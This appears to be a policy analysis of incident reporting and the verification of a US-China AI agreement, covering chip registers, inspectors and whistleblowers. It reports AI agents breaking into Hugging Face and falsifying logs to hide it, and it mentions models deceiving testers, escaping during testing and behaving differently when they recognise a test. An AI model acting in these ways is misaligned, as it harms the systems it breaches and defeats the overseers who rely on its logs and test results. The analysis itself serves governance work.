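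Specialists who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

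These thresholds would produce very different reports. An agent that entered a foreign company's computers without doing damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A model that deceived its testers inside the laboratory would meet neither, although the deception might be the earliest warning of a wider danger.

The disease regulations suggest a way to decide which AI incidents to report. Officials could ask whether an incident had caused serious harm, whether the system had behaved in a way its developer did not expect, whether the incident had affected or could affect another country, and whether another government might mistake it for an attack. If the answer to any two of these questions was yes, a notice would be required. The harmless intrusion would qualify because it was unexpected and crossed a border. A deception inside the laboratory would qualify only if officials thought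 the same behaviour could recur in a system with access to the outside world.

The two governments would also have to decide when the reporting period starts. A 24-hour period that started at the first suspicion would produce many false alarms. If it started only after an official assessment, a government could put off reporting by delaying the assessment, as Chinese officials appear to have done with COVID-19.

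A notice can also expose secrets. If a government reports that a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, it reveals both the flaw and what the model can do. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A first notice could give only the time, the kind of system and the networks at risk, and technical details could follow once the victims were safe.

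### From company to government in China

A government can report only what it knows, and in both countries companies usually find out first. Any common threshold therefore depends on the domestic reporting systems that Triolo called for.

China already has many of the rules and procedures it would need for reporting on AI. Companies that offer generative AI to the public may have to pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator before launch. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, but that companies have these duties because they provide a public service. The rules may therefore not cover models that a company uses only internally, or models whose developer only publishes the parameters for others to download.

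These are serious gaps for incident reporting, because a system can escape during testing, before the company offers it to anyone. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists that risk, along with the risks that models will deceive evaluators or improve themselves. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao noted that it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access during training.

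General cybersecurity rules fill part of the gap. Since November 2025, most Chinese network operators have had to report significant incidents to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have had to report within one hour. These rules mainly concern harm in China, so a company whose agent had copied files from a foreign university might decide it had no domestic incident to report.

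Several Chinese laws give Beijing control over what foreigners learn. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Rules issued the same year require product makers to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and forbid people to pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

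In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that millions of computers used. He told the American foundation that maintained it, which was normal practice and the quickest way to get it repaired. China's industry ministry then suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud on cyber threats for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Other companies could conclude that they should inform Beijing first, even when a foreign organisation needs the information sooner.

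The Chinese government can still keep a promise to report under these laws, and its leadership could authorise a notice in minutes. But if the leadership decides to wait, the laws leave a foreign partner few other ways to get the same information.

### From company to government in the United States

American companies are freer to tell foreigners about an accident, but until recently few rules required them to tell their own government. Since January 2026, the California statute that protects whistleblowers has also required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office.

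| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main reporting duty | National rules on cybersecurity incidents | California's statute on frontier AI |
| First recipient | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | California's emergency office |
| Deadline | Four hours for most operators, one for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Likely gap | Harm that occurs only abroad | Intrusions that injure nobody |
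| Telling foreigners | Often needs official approval | Mostly allowed, except for classified or export-controlled information |

China's deadlines are much shorter on paper. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though it also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The state may pass reports to the federal government but need not. The federal government could therefore miss a deadline under the channel because a company took two weeks to report, as California law allows.

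Every additional step makes a report less likely to arrive. Suppose a company has to notice an incident and tell a regulator, the regulator has to tell the national government, and that government has to notify its partner. If each of these four steps happened on time in 85 per cent of cases, the partner would receive timely notice of only about 52 per cent of incidents. If victims noticed half of the remaining incidents and complained directly, the figure would rise to about 76 per cent. As with CFC-11, information from outside the chain can make up for much of what the chain misses.

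The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why even an honest company may report late. VOA, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not learn until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A reporting deadline that ran from that date would have started four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

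VOA reports that the Australian government later said an OpenAI agent had also breached one of its health data portals. The American-Chinese channel would not have required anyone to tell Australia, which is not part of it. Data breach laws often require the organisation that held the data to give notice, but that organisation may not know whose software broke in. With no rule requiring developers to warn the victim's government by a deadline, OpenAI could have delayed telling Australia without breaking any AI agreement.

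### Voluntary safety commitments

Companies in both countries have also made promises of their own. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance, promising to test their models for dangers and be more open about them. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had joined American companies in a similar international pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of these promises requires a company to tell a foreign government about an accident.

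Some Chinese test results are public. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025, included safety tests that compared R1 with foreign models. The company rated R1's own safety as moderate and reported that an additional filter made it much safer. This result was unfavorable to DeepSeek because people who download the model can run it without the filter.

American developers generally publish longer safety reports, but not always on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. British members of parliament accused it of breaking the Seoul pledge, while Google said the early release had been experimental. Such reports help outsiders judge a model before or soon after its release. They are weaker evidence of whether companies will report incidents, because a company chooses when to run and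 publish a test, but an accident may happen when disclosure would harm the company most.

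## Whether technical verification can replace trust in an AI agreement

Scientists traced much of the illegal CFC-11 to eastern China without trusting China's reports. Technical verification of AI would aim to do something similar for computation. If one government could measure what another was doing, it would matter less whether courts or newspapers restrained that other government. Governments have often signed agreements without such checks. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight.

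*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, offers a demanding test case. The United States and China would promise to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on specified types of chip. They could train models as large as they liked, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a breach. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach.

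Such an agreement provides warning, which is easier to accept than a cap. Daley still thinks the agreement is plausible only if neither government expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to last would have little reason to warn its rival.

### The four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper released before formal peer review, divide verification into four tasks. The inspecting side must establish that:

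- the declared work took place as described;
- the declared work has the properties the agreement requires;
- known data centres did no other large-scale AI work;
- no large collection of undeclared chips exists.

The second task matters little in Daley's case, because the agreement does not restrict what either country trains. The fourth is the hardest, because a government can show what it ran much more easily than it can show that it ran nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof".

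A verification system deters breaches only about as well as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of breaches at declared sites but only 30 per cent at undeclared ones. A government planning a breach would choose an undeclared site, so raising the detection rate at declared sites to 99 per cent would hardly deter it.

### Counting chips and accounting for their use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. Owners would register their chips, inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would show whether any had left the building. The main gap is the millions of chips already in use, which no central register covers.

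The secretariat would then have to determine what the chips had been used for. It could re-run random parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched. It could also measure electricity use and compare the total with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think both methods have unsolved technical problems and will always leave some margin of error.

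The amount of computing that measurements could miss grows with the number of chips. Suppose a forbidden run needs at least 50 million chip-hours, and a site with 100,000 chips provides 216 million in 90 days. If the measurements could miss 5 per cent of the activity, about 11 million chip-hours might be unaccounted for at that site, which is too few for a forbidden run. Five such sites could together leave 54 million unaccounted for, which is enough. The secretariat would therefore have to set an error limit for the whole country as well as for each site.

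Some sites could avoid this accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and limiting how fast each group can exchange data with anything outside it. The chips could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently take part in a very large training run. Inspectors would check the network equipment without needing to see any code. The restriction might interfere with lawful work such as generating video, and changes in training methods could make it less effective.

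Technical verification requires laws that would make private companies register their chips, disclose sales and accept foreign cameras on their premises. In the United States, Congress might bar inspectors from seeing research data, as it did for chemical weapons inspections.

### Hardware that reports on itself

A chip could also help verify its own use. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with approved software, which could then record each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. The inspecting side would check the signature without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues say this would give the clearest view of a chip's activity, but that current chips are probably not secure enough to rely on against a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD.

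Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies. The United States would worry about Huawei's chips, and China about Nvidia's.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because the two governments could design them together and take apart a random sample. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, attached to existing chips, would take two to five years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. The method would provide raw evidence of how declared chips were used, but does not address undeclared ones.

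The host country would have to allow foreign-designed equipment into some of its most sensitive buildings and make tampering with that equipment an offence. It would also need the right to examine the equipment for hidden functions. Otherwise, its security services would have good reason to refuse to admit it.

### Inspectors, employees and intelligence agencies

Human inspectors could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspection is usable now but takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with destructive testing of hardware, are not yet feasible.

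Inspectors under an AI agreement would need legal protection as well as access. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the same protection from arrest as diplomats and makes their papers inviolable. Without a similar rule, China could handle an inspector's notes under its Counter-Espionage Law, and American prosecutors could treat them as stolen trade secrets. The host country would still want to escort inspectors, as countries do in nuclear arms control.

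Employees may know things that no sensor can measure. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building controlled by the inspecting side. There, staff could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew from their work. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. To protect trade secrets, the parties would agree in advance on which subjects staff could discuss.

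Informants would also need protection after they had spoken, and both reports suggest offering them asylum. They could be prosecuted in the United States as well as in China. An American who revealed a classified training run could go to prison, and California's whistleblower statute does not protect reports to foreign inspectors. Both countries would need new laws making a report to the secretariat lawful even when it contained secrets. Interviews would require similar guarantees, and Scher and Thiergart recommend holding the interviews in neutral settings.

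Legal culture could make a large difference here. In an invented example, 100 people know about an undeclared run. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 63 per cent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 10 per cent. The private visits are meant to reduce that fear, but they would work only if employees believed that the building was secure and their families were safe. Automation could also make a report less likely by reducing the number of people who know.

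National intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission. They can combine satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies. But satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. An agency may also be unable to publish its evidence, so other countries would have to trust it, as they do with the American accusation about Lop Nur.

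The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of readiness. They have low confidence in most of them and assume political will as strong as that behind the American response to the September 2001 attacks. A high rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle.

| Mechanism | Feasibility and time needed | What the host's law would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | High, under one year | A duty to register chips and report sales |
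| Physical inspection | High, under one year | Access to private sites and immunity for inspectors |
| Chips that report their location | High, two to four years | A duty to use approved chips or software |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Medium, two to five years | Permission to install and examine foreign-designed devices |
| Interviews | High, under one year | Permission to speak and safety guarantees |
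| Whistleblower programme | High, under one year | Protection from dismissal and prosecution, with asylum abroad |
| Satellite images | High, under one year | Nothing, though the treaty could forbid interference |

Technical studies often leave legal questions to others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Yet interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need hardly any new technology, may need the largest changes in law. Baker and colleagues also consider the effectiveness of these methods unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a breach and how loyal they are.

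### More assurance and more exposed secrets

Even a government that intended to comply might refuse these checks. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI clusters between the two. Their size and power use make them visible, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

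To check the size of a declared run, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. This information could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites support its armed forces. If the country withholds it, the other side is less certain that the declaration is true.

Daley argues that better analysis makes this conflict worse. Software that is good at spotting an undeclared run in a set of records is also good at extracting other information from them. Several months of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory experiments, and combining them with satellite images and job advertisements would reveal more. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better systems. A government that foresees this will release less, and opponents of the agreement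 in the other country can then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access. Advances in AI may also improve evasion, so both sides may feel less secure even with better monitoring.

The proposed remedy, which Daley calls "filterability" and considers unproven, would let the inspected country check that the monitoring system had collected and kept only proof of compliance.

Filtering would probably protect some secrets much better than others. If the secretariat received only a yes or no from each of 50 sites every month, the answers could not contain the parameters of a model, which take up many billions of bits, but they could still reveal when a site was busy or had failed. In Daley's case, the agreement exists to warn a rival that a large run is coming, so no filter can hide the run's timing from that rival. Daley's argument therefore applies more strongly to military sites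 and to information about a country's total computing power than to the contents of a commercial model.

The declarations may also become less informative over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then in three years a developer could match the ability of a model trained at today's threshold with one-eighth of the computation. That training run would fall below the threshold, so the developer could lawfully leave it undeclared. Lowering the threshold would require developers to declare such runs again, but it would also bring more companies and sites under inspection. Baker and colleagues doubt that limits based on computation can work indefinitely and see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

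### Chinese demands for proof

Some Chinese scholars also want verification that does not depend on trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, contrary to the usual advice. Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections while the two sides still distrusted each other. Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests on models before release, and wants systems to keep tamper-evident records afterwards. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would develop the methods together.

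Dong's proposals mostly concern what a finished model can do, whereas Daley's agreement concerns whether a training run took place. Testing models is harder in at least one respect because, as Dong acknowledges, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong also accepts that, even with verification, governments will still disagree about where to draw the limits and where the test data should come from. Dong is a scholar rather than a government spokesperson, so the article shows that the idea is open for discussion in Beijing, but not that China would admit inspectors.

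Dong is equally concerned with American motives, and argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" and "responsible scaling" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain American firms and make export controls look respectable. Dong also says that access to Anthropic's Mythos model followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

Western verification proposals give this suspicion some support. Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, because fewer governments would then have to cooperate. They add that the United States might not need an international agreement if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. Baker and colleagues also list export controls as a way to keep chips in cooperative countries. The technical reason for this is sound, but to a Chinese official it could look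 like a plan to keep China short of chips. A chip register could also show Washington which Chinese companies had obtained chips despite American restrictions.

The same technology could offer China something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules. The appeal to Beijing would depend on whether it expected Washington to keep the narrower rules.

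China might also value the agreement less than American advocates hope. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reports that Chinese companies and policymakers see little reason to slow down because they think runaway self-improvement is still far off, partly because Chinese firms have less computing power. But Chinese officials worry about American models that are good at hacking, so advance notice of a large American run could be useful to them. In that respect China, which is behind, may want the declarations more than the United States does.

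### What still depends on consent

Even if the technology works as its designers hope, both governments must still agree to join, pass the necessary laws, let the equipment in and agree on who operates it. Baker and colleagues think a neutral organisation would be easier for the inspected side to trust, but would be slower to establish and lack the intelligence resources of a major power. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) found that American and Chinese policy statements differ on the role of bodies such as the United Nations. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office employs citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

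Consent matters again when a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the secretariat watches 200 sites, one of which is hiding a training run. Its instruments detect 95 per cent of breaches and wrongly flag 2 per cent of compliant sites. That would produce about four false alarms for each real one, so a flagged site has only about a 19 per cent chance of being in breach. To establish whether it is, the secretariat would have to ask for an explanation, examine more records or visit. If it treated every alarm as a breach, the agreement might collapse within its first year.

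Baker and colleagues propose that an agreement could make refusing such a visit a violation in itself. But that would not get the inspectors in, just as it did not with Russia under New START. The partner would have to decide whether to resume its own undeclared runs, impose sanctions or accept the uncertainty.

Enforcement would depend less on the host's consent if the chips themselves enforced the agreement. Such a chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid licence, which the inspecting side would renew as long as the owner complied. If a government ignored an adverse finding, its chips would slow down. But the other side, or anyone who stole its keys, could damage the country's economy by withholding licences. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the inspecting side see each licence request without being able to veto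 it. The second option is safer for the host, but the inspecting side would have to respond to violations through diplomacy. Chip-based enforcement would reduce the need for trust more than any other technology once it was in place, but governments would have to trust each other a great deal to accept it in the first place.

Verification changes what a partner must be trusted to do. At a declared data centre with cameras and sensors, the independence of the host's courts would matter fairly little. The search for undeclared chips would still depend heavily on informants, and therefore on whether people could speak safely. Courts would also matter if inspectors needed search warrants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists search warrants among 28 possible ways of verifying limits on AI research.

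### Military use and incident reports

Large training runs are the easiest AI activity to verify because they need thousands of chips for months, while military use has no comparable physical sign. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a total ban on military AI unworkable. They think states could prohibit particular uses if the bans were clear and verifiable, but expect that any military capability based on software would be hard to verify.

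Military AI is harder to verify than missiles were. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could still tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. But no measurement from outside a drone shows whether its software will wait for an officer's approval. Even if inspectors tested the software, the owner could install a different version after they left. Many military systems also need too few chips to show up in a count of large-scale computing. Even after joint exercises, the two sides would have to take each other's word about what happened in a war.

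Incident reports are somewhat easier to check after the event. If a company's systems kept tamper-evident records of what each AI agent did, investigators could determine when an intrusion began and when engineers first saw a warning. Such records would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs. But the secretariat could not learn of an incident from the records unless someone read them, and no company would let a foreign body read all of its logs. The secretariat might instead check a random sample in a secure facility, or ask for particular records after a victim complained. An accident that stayed inside one laboratory would have no outside victim, so its discovery would depend mainly on the company's honesty and on whether an employee was willing to report it.
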